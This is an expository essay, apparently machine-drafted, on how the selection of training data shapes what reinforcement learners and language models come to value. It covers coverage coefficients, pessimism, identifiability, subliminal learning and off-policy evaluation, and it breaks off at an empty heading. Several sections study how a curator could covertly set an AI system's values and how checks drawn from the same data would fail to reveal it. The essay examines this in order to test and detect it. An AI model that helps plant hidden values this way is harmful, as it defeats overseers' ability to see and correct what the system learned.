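# How the Choice of Exploration Data Shapes the Values a Learner Ends Up With

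## How training data can decide what a learner values

Exploration data are the records from which a machine learns how to act. They show which situations came up, what a person or program did in them, and usually some mark of how well it went. A delivery robot might learn from a year of an operator's driving, and a chatbot from a million example answers. Any such collection is incomplete, since a person or program chose which routes or questions to include and nothing outside that choice was recorded. The question is how much this selection determines what the machine ends up preferring, beyond the effects of the reward it receives and the algorithm that trains it. If the selection determines a lot, whoever curates the data for an AI system might be able to set its values without anyone else noticing.

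### Learning from records

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for tasks where a system makes a series of decisions (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, and the two actions are running the heater and leaving it off. The reward is a number that scores each moment, 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as running the heater with probability 1 below 70°F and probability 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts with a more or less random policy and shifts, over many rounds of trial and error, toward the actions that led to reward.

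Reward alone is a poor guide from one moment to the next. At 60°F both actions earn zero right now, though only one of them warms the room. Many algorithms therefore keep a value estimate as well, a number for the future reward they expect from an action:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, E is the average over what might happen, the r's are the rewards at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the room needs three steps of heating to reach the target band, where it then stays. Switching on and switching off give the same immediate reward, but switching on has a value of 0.9³/(1 − 0.9), or about 7.3. If one idle step delays the arrival by two steps, switching off has a value of about 5.9.

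The behaviour policy is the policy whose actions produced the data, and it may well be a person's. If a household never lets the living room fall below 65°F, its heating log contains nothing about 50°F, and a thermostat that learns from the log has to guess what to do at that temperature. The support of the data is the set of situations and actions that occur in them with non-zero probability, so 50°F lies outside it. Coverage is the degree to which the data include the situations a particular policy would encounter and the actions it would take. Theorists measure it with the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a situation-action pair to how often the data contain that pair.

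Offline reinforcement learning is learning from a fixed log, with no chance to try anything new. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why this limitation can be worth accepting. In medicine, teaching or online recommendation, people are part of the environment. Good simulators of people are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real patients can hurt them, while logs of normal operations can be collected without changing how decisions are made. The drawback is that the learner has to answer "what if" questions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats these questions as central to the difficulty, since the aim is to find a policy that acts differently from the recorded one, and presumably better.

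In on-policy training, the learner generates its own data as it learns. Lambert points out that, strictly, the data must come from the learner's current version, but people who train language models often use the term for responses from an earlier checkpoint of the same model too. In both cases the data is still selected, because the learner acts as its own behaviour policy and so determines which actions appear in the data. If it never tries an action, it knows as little about that action as a learner trained on a log that omits it.

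The same terms apply to language models. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability it gives to them. People or another model can write the examples. Lambert's account of two well-known recipes shows a shift from human-written to model-written examples. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from roughly 10,000 examples, most of them human-written. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, learned from about a million. Other companies' models, such as GPT-4o, wrote most of these, so the behaviour policy for Tülu 3 was largely those models.

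Preference optimization usually comes after SFT and trains on judgments of which of several candidate responses is better. In the common form a judge sees two responses to a prompt x, chooses one (y₁) and rejects the other (y₂). The standard model of such choices assumes a hidden score r and sets

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning. Some methods train a separate reward model to supply r and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and fits the language model's own probabilities to the judgments. Only differences between candidates enter the formula in either case. If both candidates always share some quality, any credit the judges would give for it cancels out,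 and their choices cannot show whether they care about it.

### Three things called "value"

The value estimate is a forecast of the reward, so we can measure its error once the reward is given.

People also use "value" for a reward function inferred from human judgments. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the method as inferring a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to person. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from people's behaviour instead. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car explicitly rewarded for parallel parking, which can earn the full reward while boxing in other cars. The courtesy that would prevent this is part of the human's reward function, which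 nobody wrote down. In this sense, a "value" is a model of what people want, and the trained system may or may not act on it.

Values, in the plural, are stable tendencies in what a trained system chooses across situations, including new ones. A system can have them without a reward or a value function. A chatbot trained only with SFT received no reward in that training, yet it may lean the same way whenever immigration comes up. Nor does a system automatically pursue the reward it is trained on. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which is different from instilling a desire for reward. The essay drew objections when it appeared, but I think the distinction between what a trainer rewards and what the trained system pursues holds whether or not the larger thesis is right.

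How researchers measure values in this last sense depends on how strictly they define them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a language model's values as hidden positions and record the stances that express them. They ask a model many questions on one topic, classify each response as support, neutral or oppose, and average the results to get a probability for each stance. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) likewise defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model's text can express, such as honesty or clarity. These definitions are easy to apply, but the resulting measurements cover only the questions asked. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) sets a stricter standard: if a model has a character beyond role-play, its values and preferences should hold across situations and over time. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is stricter still and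 does not count every stable pattern of output as a value. It requires a value-like disposition to shape planning as well as action, and to persist when there is no approval to gain.

Defining values as tendencies of choice requires a learner to show the tendency in new situations, but it doesn't require an inner commitment, which would be hard to establish. Under this definition, a robot that spares flowers only on paths it has already driven has not yet shown that it values them.

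### The delivery robot

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot on logs from one campus, where an operator steered it from the depot to various doors. The operator kept to the gravel paths, which on every logged trip were also the shortest route and touched no flower beds. A robot trained on these logs could learn "be fast", "spare the flowers" or "copy the operator", since all three goals lead to the same turn at every junction. More driving on the same routes does not help, because the three goals would still lead to the same turns.

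Then the company moves the robot to a second site, with three paths from the depot to the library.

| Path at the new site | Length | Flower beds crossed | Goal that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 60 m | 1 | Be fast |
| Brick walk | 90 m | 0 | Spare the flowers |
| Gravel lane | 130 m | 1 | Copy the operator |

In the third row, no operator has ever driven at the new site, so a copying robot chooses the surface that most resembles those in the logs, which is gravel. It could instead have copied the operator's habit of turning left at the gate, since the logs don't rule that out either. Amin and colleagues observe that copying works well as long as the same task repeats. That no longer holds when the robot moves to a new site.

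*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case. An engineer who considers only grass and dirt writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later meets lava. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour in the original setting, so the paper proposes that the robot should treat the two as equally likely, whichever one the engineer wrote down. The delivery robot's case is in one way worse, because the gap is harder to notice. A careful person could at least list lava as missing from the engineer's world, but the flower beds were in plain view on the first campus, and anyone who watched the robot pass them would have said that it had learned to leave them alone.

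A case where the goals conflict would separate them. One logged trip on which the operator took a longer route to avoid a bed would count heavily against "be fast". Amin and colleagues note that behaviour in a single task always fits infinitely many reward functions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives conditions under which behaviour from sufficiently different environments, rather than more behaviour from the same one, narrows these to a single reward function, up to a constant.

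### Four routes from data to values

Training data can most simply shape what a learner values by never showing it an option. Say the first campus has an underpass that would halve the trip to the chemistry building, and no log includes it. A robot rewarded only for speed has no basis for estimating the underpass's value and may never use it. To an observer, the robot seems to dislike underpasses. Turner's essay makes the same point about people, arguing that the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't imply that anyone must become a drug addict, because they assume a learner that explores far more than any sensible one would.

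Training data can also shape a learner's values through the algorithm. Many offline methods use pessimism, scoring poorly recorded actions low to keep the learner near its data. If the robot travels one metre per second and loses one point per second, the lawn at the new site should score −60, the brick walk −90 and the gravel lane −130. But if the algorithm subtracts 100 points for any surface missing from the logs, the lawn falls to −160 and the brick walk to −190. The gravel lane, which is in the logs, stays at −130 and wins, although the reward concerns only speed. Pessimism thus makes the learner avoid the unlogged surfaces, whereas the underpass was merely unknown to it. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) suggest nudging an agent this way by deliberately biasing the data's coverage, an idea that grew out of training agents on wrong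 rewards.

The data may also fit several goals, as they do on the first campus. Which goal the learner adopts then depends on the design of the network, its earlier training, or which feature is easier to detect. In Turner's example, an agent earns reward for reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object around, so training strengthens "reach the goal" and "reach red things" equally. This ambiguity gives a curator less control than pessimism does. Leaving out the cases that would separate two goals keeps both possible, but to control which one the learner adopts, the curator must also know which one it tends to learn.

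Finally, the learner can inherit traits from whoever produced the data. If the operator always slowed down outside the café, a robot that imitates the operator will slow down there too, even though this has nothing to do with deliveries. A teacher model can likewise pass on its tone, caution and opinions along with the skill the curator wanted. Those traits are visible in the examples, but in subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait that the examples don't show. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that loves cats, whose student can become fond of them by training on unrelated data, such as number sequences the teacher continued.

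Behaviour alone often doesn't show how the training data led to it. A robot may take the gravel lane because it is penalised for driving on unfamiliar surfaces, because it settled on "copy the operator" when other goals fitted equally well, or because it picked up one driver's quirk. The right fix depends on the cause. A milder penalty would help in the first case but not in the last, where the company would need a different driver on the same routes.

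### Three tests for quiet control

The claim that curated data can lock in a system's values without anyone noticing combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that data shapes a learner's values, an experiment should vary only the data selection and keep the starting network, reward and algorithm the same. It should then compare the learners' choices in situations that neither selection contained. For the robot, this means training one copy on the original logs and another on logs from a campus where taking short paths conflicts with avoiding flower beds, then testing both at a third site. If the algorithm changes along with the data, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Even a clean result may hold only for the algorithm tested, since a data selection that works through pessimism might not affect a learner without it.

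The change is secret only if checks drawn from the same data fail to reveal it. The usual check is to hold back a tenth of the logged trips and see whether the robot agrees with the operator on them. All three robots score 100%. An afternoon of testing at the new site would reveal the difference as soon as the robots reached a flower bed. Secrecy therefore depends on which checks are used, and a curator who also supplies the test data is much better placed to hide the change than one who does not.

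The tendency must also survive later training. If the fast robot loses points for its first crushed tulip and goes around the beds from then on, the original logs gave it little more than a starting point. The later training must include cases that could correct the robot. Another year on the first campus would include none, so the robot's failure to change there would prove nothing. Persistence is a matter of degree, and a useful measure is how much corrective data it takes to remove a tendency compared with how much data it took to create it. If a simulated robot passes the first test and a language model passes the third, that does not show that any single system would pass both.

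## Theory of learning: what a fixed dataset can and cannot teach

The delivery robot's operator drove some routes every day, some rarely and the underpass never. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning summarize this unevenness in one number per policy, the coverage coefficient, and prove what a learner can achieve at a given value of it. In effect, they work out how many records a learner needs to learn each thing the operator seldom did, and for some things no number of records is enough.

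### Measuring coverage

Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its steps in which a policy π is in situation s and takes action a. Let d_D(s, a) be the share of the records that show the same pair. The coverage coefficient of π is

C_π = max over all (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

Jiang and Xie treat 0/0 as 0, since a pair that the policy never visits does no harm, and treat any positive number divided by 0 as infinity. A discount factor also gives later steps less weight in d_π, but the following example ignores discounting.

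Suppose the robot makes two decisions on each trip. At the gate it takes the gravel, the brick walk or the lawn. All three lead to a fork, where it turns left or right. Policy 1 always takes the brick walk and then turns left. Policy 2 does the same, except that it crosses the lawn on one trip in a hundred.

| Situation and action | Share of data | Policy 1 | Ratio | Policy 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
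| Gate, gravel | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, brick | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.495 | 4.95 |
| Gate, lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | infinite |
| Fork, left | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Fork, right | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy 1 has a coefficient of 5 because it always takes a walk that the operator took on one trip in five. Policy 2 has an infinite coefficient solely because of the rare lawn crossing. The operator's own policy has a coefficient of 1, which is the lowest possible because both columns of shares add up to 1.

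When the coefficient is infinite, collecting more of the same data may not help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A learner can go left for a guaranteed reward of 1, or right into a room with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the data contain no presses of either. The records would be the same whichever button gives the reward, so even a learner with infinitely many of them would have to guess once it was in the room.

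A learner that generalises can sometimes get around this. Jiang and Xie describe tighter versions of the coefficient for cases where every candidate value function is a weighted sum of known features. The data then have to cover the features a policy produces, but need not contain the exact situations. If the robot's candidate functions score a path by its length alone, logs of short and long gravel paths are enough to score a path across a lawn that no log contains. That score assumes the surface doesn't matter, and logs of gravel can't test that assumption.

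### How coverage enters the error

Suppose a learner has fitted a value estimate f for a policy π and uses it to forecast J(π), the total discounted reward that π would earn on average. Jiang and Xie bound the error of this forecast using the Bellman error e, which is the estimate at one step minus the sum of the reward received there and the discounted estimate at the next step. With γ = 1, if the robot's estimate at the gate is −90, the reward for the next stretch is −10, and the estimate after that is −70, then e = −90 − (−10 − 70) = −10.

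If we add up these mismatches along a trip, the intermediate estimates cancel. What remains is the first estimate minus the reward that the trip really earned. On average, then,

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_π[e] / (1 − γ)

where J_f(π) is the forecast and E_π is the average over the pairs that π visits. An average is never larger in size than the root of the average square, so

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(E_π[e²]) / (1 − γ)

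The learner has no visits from π, only the data, so it can keep the average of e² small over the data but not directly over π's own visits. This is the step where coverage comes in. Since π visits no pair more than C_π times as often as the data contain it,

E_π[e²] ≤ C_π · E_D[e²]

Training takes care of the right-hand side. With n records, a finite set F of candidate functions and a largest possible total reward V_max, E_D[e²] is at most about V_max² · log(|F|/δ) / n, except with a small probability δ. Putting the steps together gives

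error ≲ V_max / (1 − γ) · √(C_π · log(|F|/δ) / n)

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. For the same guarantee, the brick-walk policy needs five times as many records as the operator's own policy. For the policy that sometimes crosses the lawn, the bound is infinite whatever n is.

The training step needs a condition called Bellman completeness. If you use any candidate function to compute what the values one step earlier should be, the result must also be a candidate. Including the true value function among the candidates isn't enough. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which a standard fitting method diverges despite infinite data and a one-parameter family of candidates that includes the true value function. Completeness is also awkward to aim for, because adding candidates can break it.

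### Competing with every policy or with one

Choosing a good policy is harder than forecasting how one policy will perform. The learner has to compare many policies and pick the one with the best forecast, so a single large overestimate can lead it to pick a bad one. The simplest safeguard is all-policy coverage, which requires a modest coefficient for every candidate policy. Few logs come close to meeting this requirement, and in some environments none could. If the choices form a tree with four branches at each of ten levels, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, paths, and Jiang and Xie note that the worst coefficient is then at least a million for any dataset.

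Pessimism weakens the requirement. Jiang and Xie explain it with a bandit, a problem with one situation and several actions, or arms, that pay noisy rewards. Their example has three arms, and with invented numbers it might look like this:

| Arm | True mean | Estimate from data | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.25 to 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.72 |

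The data contain few pulls of arm 2, and those few happened to give high rewards. A learner that chooses the arm with the highest estimate picks arm 2 and loses 0.50 relative to the best arm. A pessimistic learner chooses the arm whose interval has the highest lower end, which is arm 3, and loses 0.10.

Its loss also has a ceiling that depends only on the uncertainty about the best arm, arm 1, however uncertain the other arms are. The learner picks the arm with the highest lower end, so the chosen arm's lower end is at least as high as arm 1's. The chosen arm's true mean is at least as high as its own lower end, so the loss is at most the distance from arm 1's true mean to arm 1's lower end, here 0.20.

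Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that the naive rule can do badly even when the data are excellent. In their example, one arm has a mean reward of 1 and the other a mean of 0. Of N records, N − 1 come from the good arm and one comes from the bad arm, all with standard normal noise. The best policy's coefficient is N/(N − 1), close to the ideal value of 1. Yet picking the arm with the higher average has an expected loss of at least 0.075 for every N, because the noise in the bad arm's single record never averages out. For large N, a direct calculation gives a loss of about 0.16.

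Their pessimistic rule subtracts √(2 log(4A/δ) / N_a) from each arm's average, where A is the number of arms and N_a is the number of records of arm a. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, it subtracts about 0.1 from the good arm's average and 3.2 from the bad arm's, so it would choose the bad arm in about one in 45,000 datasets. In general, the loss is at most 4√(C log(4A/δ) / N) with probability 1 − δ, once N is large enough relative to C. C is the coefficient of the best arm alone, and the learner doesn't have to know it.

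A similar result holds over many steps. Jiang and Xie prove that a suitable pessimistic learner falls short of any comparison policy by at most a bound of the same form as the one above, with that policy's coefficient in it. The data need to cover only the comparison policy, a condition theorists call single-policy coverage. This is far weaker than all-policy coverage, but if the data do not cover the best policy, the guarantee applies only relative to the best policy they do cover.

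A pessimistic delivery robot can therefore satisfy its guarantee without ever using the underpass. More logs of the same routes make this worse, if anything, because they shrink the penalty on the gravel lane while the penalty on the underpass stays at its maximum.

### When good coverage is not enough

These guarantees all use Bellman completeness or a related condition. Nan Jiang and a co-author conjectured in 2019 that a learner could not do without such a condition, even with good coverage and a list of candidate value functions that contains the correct one. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021).

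The proof builds two families of environments that look alike in the data. In campus terms, a robot at the depot chooses between two doors. Door 1 leads to a known payoff of 3/8. Door 2 leads to a courtyard, and from there at random to either a prize worth 1 or an empty lot. There are a great many courtyards, and Door 2 can reach only some of them, but the data cover them all equally. From the unreachable courtyards, the recorded moves lead to the empty lot or to a third place, Z.

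| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of courtyards that door 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a reachable courtyard | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Prize rate across all courtyards in the data | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Rate of reaching Z across all courtyards in the data | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better door | Door 1 | Door 2 |

The overall rates match, so the learner can't use them to tell which world the robot is in. The payoff at Z differs between the worlds, but the data omit it. The coverage condition allows this because no policy can reach Z. The learner can therefore tell the worlds apart only by seeing the same courtyards repeatedly and working out which are reachable. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of situations. With a trillion situations, that is 10,000 times a constant. This holds even though every policy has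 a coefficient of at most 16 and the learner has only two candidate functions, one of which is exactly right for every policy.

The trouble here comes from surplus records, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the data had contained only courtyards that door 2 can reach, a few dozen records would have been enough to tell a prize rate of 1/4 from one of 1/2. Curators can evidently obscure an answer by adding irrelevant records as well as by leaving out relevant ones. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data generated by actual policies, which never includes unreachable places. The required number of records still grows, either as a power of the number of situations or exponentially in the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task.

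Extra knowledge of another kind does help. Zhan and colleagues add a second list of candidates, which must contain the ratio of the good policy's visits to the data's. With that list and a penalty for straying from the data, single-policy coverage is enough, even without Bellman completeness. This is consistent with the lower bound because, in the courtyard construction, a list that was sure to contain the right ratio would be enormous, with an entry for each possible set of reachable courtyards.

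### Fixing the logging policy in advance

In the courtyard problem, the theorist chose the data to be unhelpful. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead let the data collector choose any logging policy, but the collector must fix it before learning anything about the environment. A hospital might face this restriction if a board had to approve its trial plan before the trial began.

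Even with the best logging policy, they prove, a learner needs on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes to get within ε of the optimum, where A is the number of actions, S the number of situations and H the number of steps in an episode. With four actions, ten steps and at least eleven situations, the numerator is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. For ε = 0.1 this comes to about 105 million episodes, up to a constant factor.

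The hard case is a combination lock. At each of ten stages, one of four actions moves the learner forward and the other three lead to a dead end. The main reward comes after the last stage. A policy that acts at random gets through once in 4¹⁰ episodes on average. Because the reward is noisy, the log must contain on the order of 1/ε² successful passes to estimate it to within ε, which takes on the order of 4¹⁰/ε² episodes. Each stage needs its own state, so in an environment with S states the exponent is at most S − 1. If either S or the horizon H is small, learning from passive data is feasible.

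The lock also connects this result to the coverage coefficient. The policy that opens the lock takes the right action at the last stage in every episode, while that step appears in the random log once in 4¹⁰ episodes, so the ratio of the two frequencies is 4¹⁰. Xiao and colleagues prove a nearly matching upper bound by showing that no policy can visit a state-action pair more than about A^min(H, S) times as often as random logging does.

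Any departure from uniform randomness makes the worst case worse, because the combination may consist of the actions that the logging policy takes least often. If a policy takes one action 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, a lock whose combination uses only those three opens once in 10¹⁰ episodes, about ten thousand times less often than under uniform random play.

Xiao and colleagues show that a good logging policy need not help. Their exponential bound still applies when the logging policy is within 2ε of the optimum and the goal is a policy within ε. The log may show in detail how to earn what the logging policy earns, but if the remaining improvement lies behind a combination lock, that detail doesn't help the learner find the combination.

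This fits the guarantee for pessimistic learners. Good logs make it easy to match the policy that produced them, but finding a better one can still be exponentially hard. Xiao and colleagues also complain that the field's encouraging benchmark results come almost entirely from data collected by noisy versions of near-optimal policies, which favours algorithms that stay close to their data.

### Exploring before the reward is known

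A learner that can adapt as it collects data no longer needs exponentially many episodes. It finds the right action at the lock's first stage within four tries, then repeats that action while it works on the second stage. Continuing this way, it learns the whole combination in at most forty episodes.

Reward-free exploration turns this into a general procedure. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner first runs episodes with any policies it chooses and sees no reward. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the data it already has. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave an algorithm that can handle any number of reward functions after about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that every algorithm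 needs at least the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, a bound that earlier algorithms already achieve. If the reward comes from a list of moderate size, the leading term falls to SAH³/ε².

The next table compares the leading terms for four actions. Multiplying an entry by 1/ε² gives the number of episodes, up to constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

| How the data arise | Leading term | S = 11, H = 10 | S = 21, H = 20 |
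|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy fixed in advance, one reward | A^min(S−1, H) | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion |
| Active exploration, any reward | S²AH³ | 484,000 | 14.1 million |
| Active exploration, reward from a moderate list | SAH³ | 44,000 | 672,000 |

At ten steps, exploring for every possible reward takes about half as much data as passive logging for a single reward. At twenty steps, passive logging takes nearly 80,000 times as much data as exploring.

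Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the coverage an agent builds by exploring with the coverage it inherits from a log. The difference matters for values because thorough exploration data don't favor any goal. The same records could be used to compute the best policy for a courier that cares only about speed and the best policy for one that spares flowers, provided they note where the flower beds are. A curator could then no longer influence the learner by leaving things out. But these results hold for environments where the number of situations, S, is manageable. If a situation is the text so far, and each word comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word texts, so exploration that scales with S² is infeasible.

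### Recent results on partial coverage

In practice, most logs cover a few policies well and the rest badly or not at all. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that learning from such a log can fail even when the data cover the optimal policy, the candidate value functions include that policy's value function, and Bellman completeness holds.

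In their construction, the learner first chooses between two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. Each action leads into its own large group of rooms, and each group leads to its own final hall. In the hall behind the better action, the recorded choice gives a reward of 1. In the other hall, the recorded choice gives 0, and two other choices, with rewards of 1 and −2, never appear in the data. The best choice in either hall gives 1, so the true value function is the same for every room, and knowing it doesn't help to tell the groups apart.

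A learner that lacks this knowledge should stick to the recorded choice in both halls, so it needs to reach the hall where that choice is rewarded. To do so, it can either detect the difference Δ between the first two actions, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or find the same room in two kinds of record, one showing how to enter it and one showing where it leads, which takes on the order of √S records. If it does neither, it loses about half a point on average. With Δ = 0.01 and a great many rooms, it needs roughly 10,000 records to avoid a loss of 0.5, although the two actions differ in value by only 0.01 for someone who acts optimally afterwards. In simpler problems, confusing two actions that differ by Δ leads to a loss of at most Δ.

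Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from partial data involves two separate difficulties: estimating values, and deciding what to do about the uncertainty that remains. They illustrate the second with two forms of pessimism. Suppose the data leave two worlds possible:

| | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action x | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Action y | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Best achievable | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

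One learner follows the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, which is x. The other assumes it is in the world where the best achievable reward is lowest, world 2, and takes the best action there, which is y. The first learner risks losing 0.02 and the second risks losing 1. They have the same records and reward and consider the same two worlds, and either could reasonably be called cautious. An observer who saw only their choices might well conclude that they wanted different things.

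Liu and colleagues also list conditions that make the decision manageable, including a clear gap between the best action and the runner-up. Another is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which, combined with accurate value estimates, brings back an error that grows with √(C/n). Their guarantee for this case applies to the reward minus the penalty, so the learner is provably good at an objective that includes staying close to the reference policy.

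### What the theorems leave out

All of these results assume that the reward has already been chosen. Chen and colleagues, for problems with many steps, and Xiao and colleagues, for their upper bound, assume for simplicity that the learner knows the reward function. In the other results, the learner gets the reward from the records or receives it after exploration. For the delivery robot, "be fast", "spare the flowers" and "copy the operator" are three different problems. The theorems apply to each separately, but they have no bearing on which one a robot will learn from trips on which all three agree. A policy's coverage coefficient doesn't include the reward, so the gravel lane is equally well covered whatever the robot's goal is.

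The theorems also concern guarantees, so an infinite coefficient means only that nobody can promise a good result. A robot that has never seen a lawn may still cross it perfectly well. The lower bounds likewise show that every algorithm fails in some environment, but they don't describe how a particular algorithm performs in the environment it is actually in.

When the log never shows an action, whether the robot takes it can depend on how the algorithm fills the gap. The simplest algorithm in Xiao and colleagues' paper estimates from the log where each action leads, then plans as if the estimates were true. For an action missing from the log, it sets the probability of every next situation to zero, so in the calculation nothing happens after that action. If the robot loses a point per second, the calculation counts only one step's loss for entering the unlogged lawn, so the robot heads for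 it. If the task gives positive rewards instead, the same zeros make the lawn look nearly worthless, and the robot keeps off. By contrast, Chen and colleagues treat every next situation as equally likely before they apply their penalty.

Xiao and colleagues remark that how the blanks are filled in has no essential effect on their result. This is true of the number of episodes the guarantee requires, but the choice can still determine which way the robot turns at the edge of the lawn. In a neural network, nobody fills in the blanks explicitly. The network's outputs for unrecorded actions depend on its architecture, its starting weights and the records it was trained on, and finding out what those outputs are takes experiments.

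## Theory of evaluation: what a fixed dataset can and cannot test

Before running such an experiment, a company might try to check a trained robot against the records it already has. This works well for many machine-learning systems. For example, a tester can estimate an image classifier's error rate by counting its mistakes on 1,000 labelled photographs set aside for the test. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate. This holds for any classifier, because the photographs stay the same whichever classifier labels them. A policy's actions, however, determine where the robot goes next, and the records show only where the operator went. Off-policy evaluation tries to use data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do.

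### Reweighting the log

The basic method, importance sampling, gives a logged trip more weight if the new policy would choose its path more often than the operator did. Suppose the operator takes the gravel path on 80% of trips, with an average return of 0.6, and the brick walk on 20%, with an average return of 0.9. A new policy would take each path half the time. Brick trips get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and gravel trips a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is what the new policy would earn.

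For trips of H steps, the weight is a product of such ratios, one per step:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_D(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the policy under test and π_D is the behaviour policy. The estimate is the average of w · G over the logged trips, where G is a trip's total discounted reward.

To see why this is unbiased, write out the probability of a whole trip τ. It is the probability of the starting situation, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each resulting situation. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio, and w = Pr_π(τ) / Pr_D(τ). Averaging over the log then gives

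E_D[w · G] = Σ_τ Pr_D(τ) · (Pr_π(τ) / Pr_D(τ)) · G(τ) = Σ_τ Pr_π(τ) · G(τ) = J(π)

The middle step is valid only if every trip that π might take has a nonzero probability of appearing in the log. A trip with Pr_D(τ) = 0 drops out of the sum, as if its return were zero.

An unbiased estimate can still be useless. Let C_A be the largest ratio π/π_D at any single step. A weight can then be as large as (C_A)^H. Since the weights average 1, their average square is also at most (C_A)^H, and Jiang and Xie derive the bound

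error ≲ V_max · √((C_A)^H · log(1/δ) / n)

For a fixed accuracy, the number of trips must therefore grow in proportion to (C_A)^H. If the new policy stays very close to the old one, with C_A = 1.05, twenty steps give a factor of only 2.7. If instead the logged actions were chosen between two options by coin flip and the new policy is deterministic, C_A = 2 and twenty steps give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A logged trip then contributes to the estimate only if all twenty actions match the new policy's, and its return is multiplied by 1,048,576. With 100,000 trips, there is a 91% chance that none match, and the estimate is zero. If the new policy always earns a return of 1, a log of that size with a single match gives an estimate of 10.5.

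*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small example. In the logged runs, a coin flip decides at each of four points whether to keep or replace an engine. The policy being tested replaces only high-mileage engines. One of the twelve runs matches this policy at all four decisions. That run gets a weight of 16 and the others get 0, so the estimate depends on that run alone, and it comes out at 2.97 when the true value is 2.05. The variance of the weights is 2^H − 1 for H decisions, which is 3 for two decisions and 1,023 for ten.

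Error bars may not reveal the problem, because they are computed from the same sample. In another of Rawat's simulations, the true variance of the weights rises from 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated runs falls instead, because almost all the true variance comes from runs too rare to appear in the sample.

### What the situation adds

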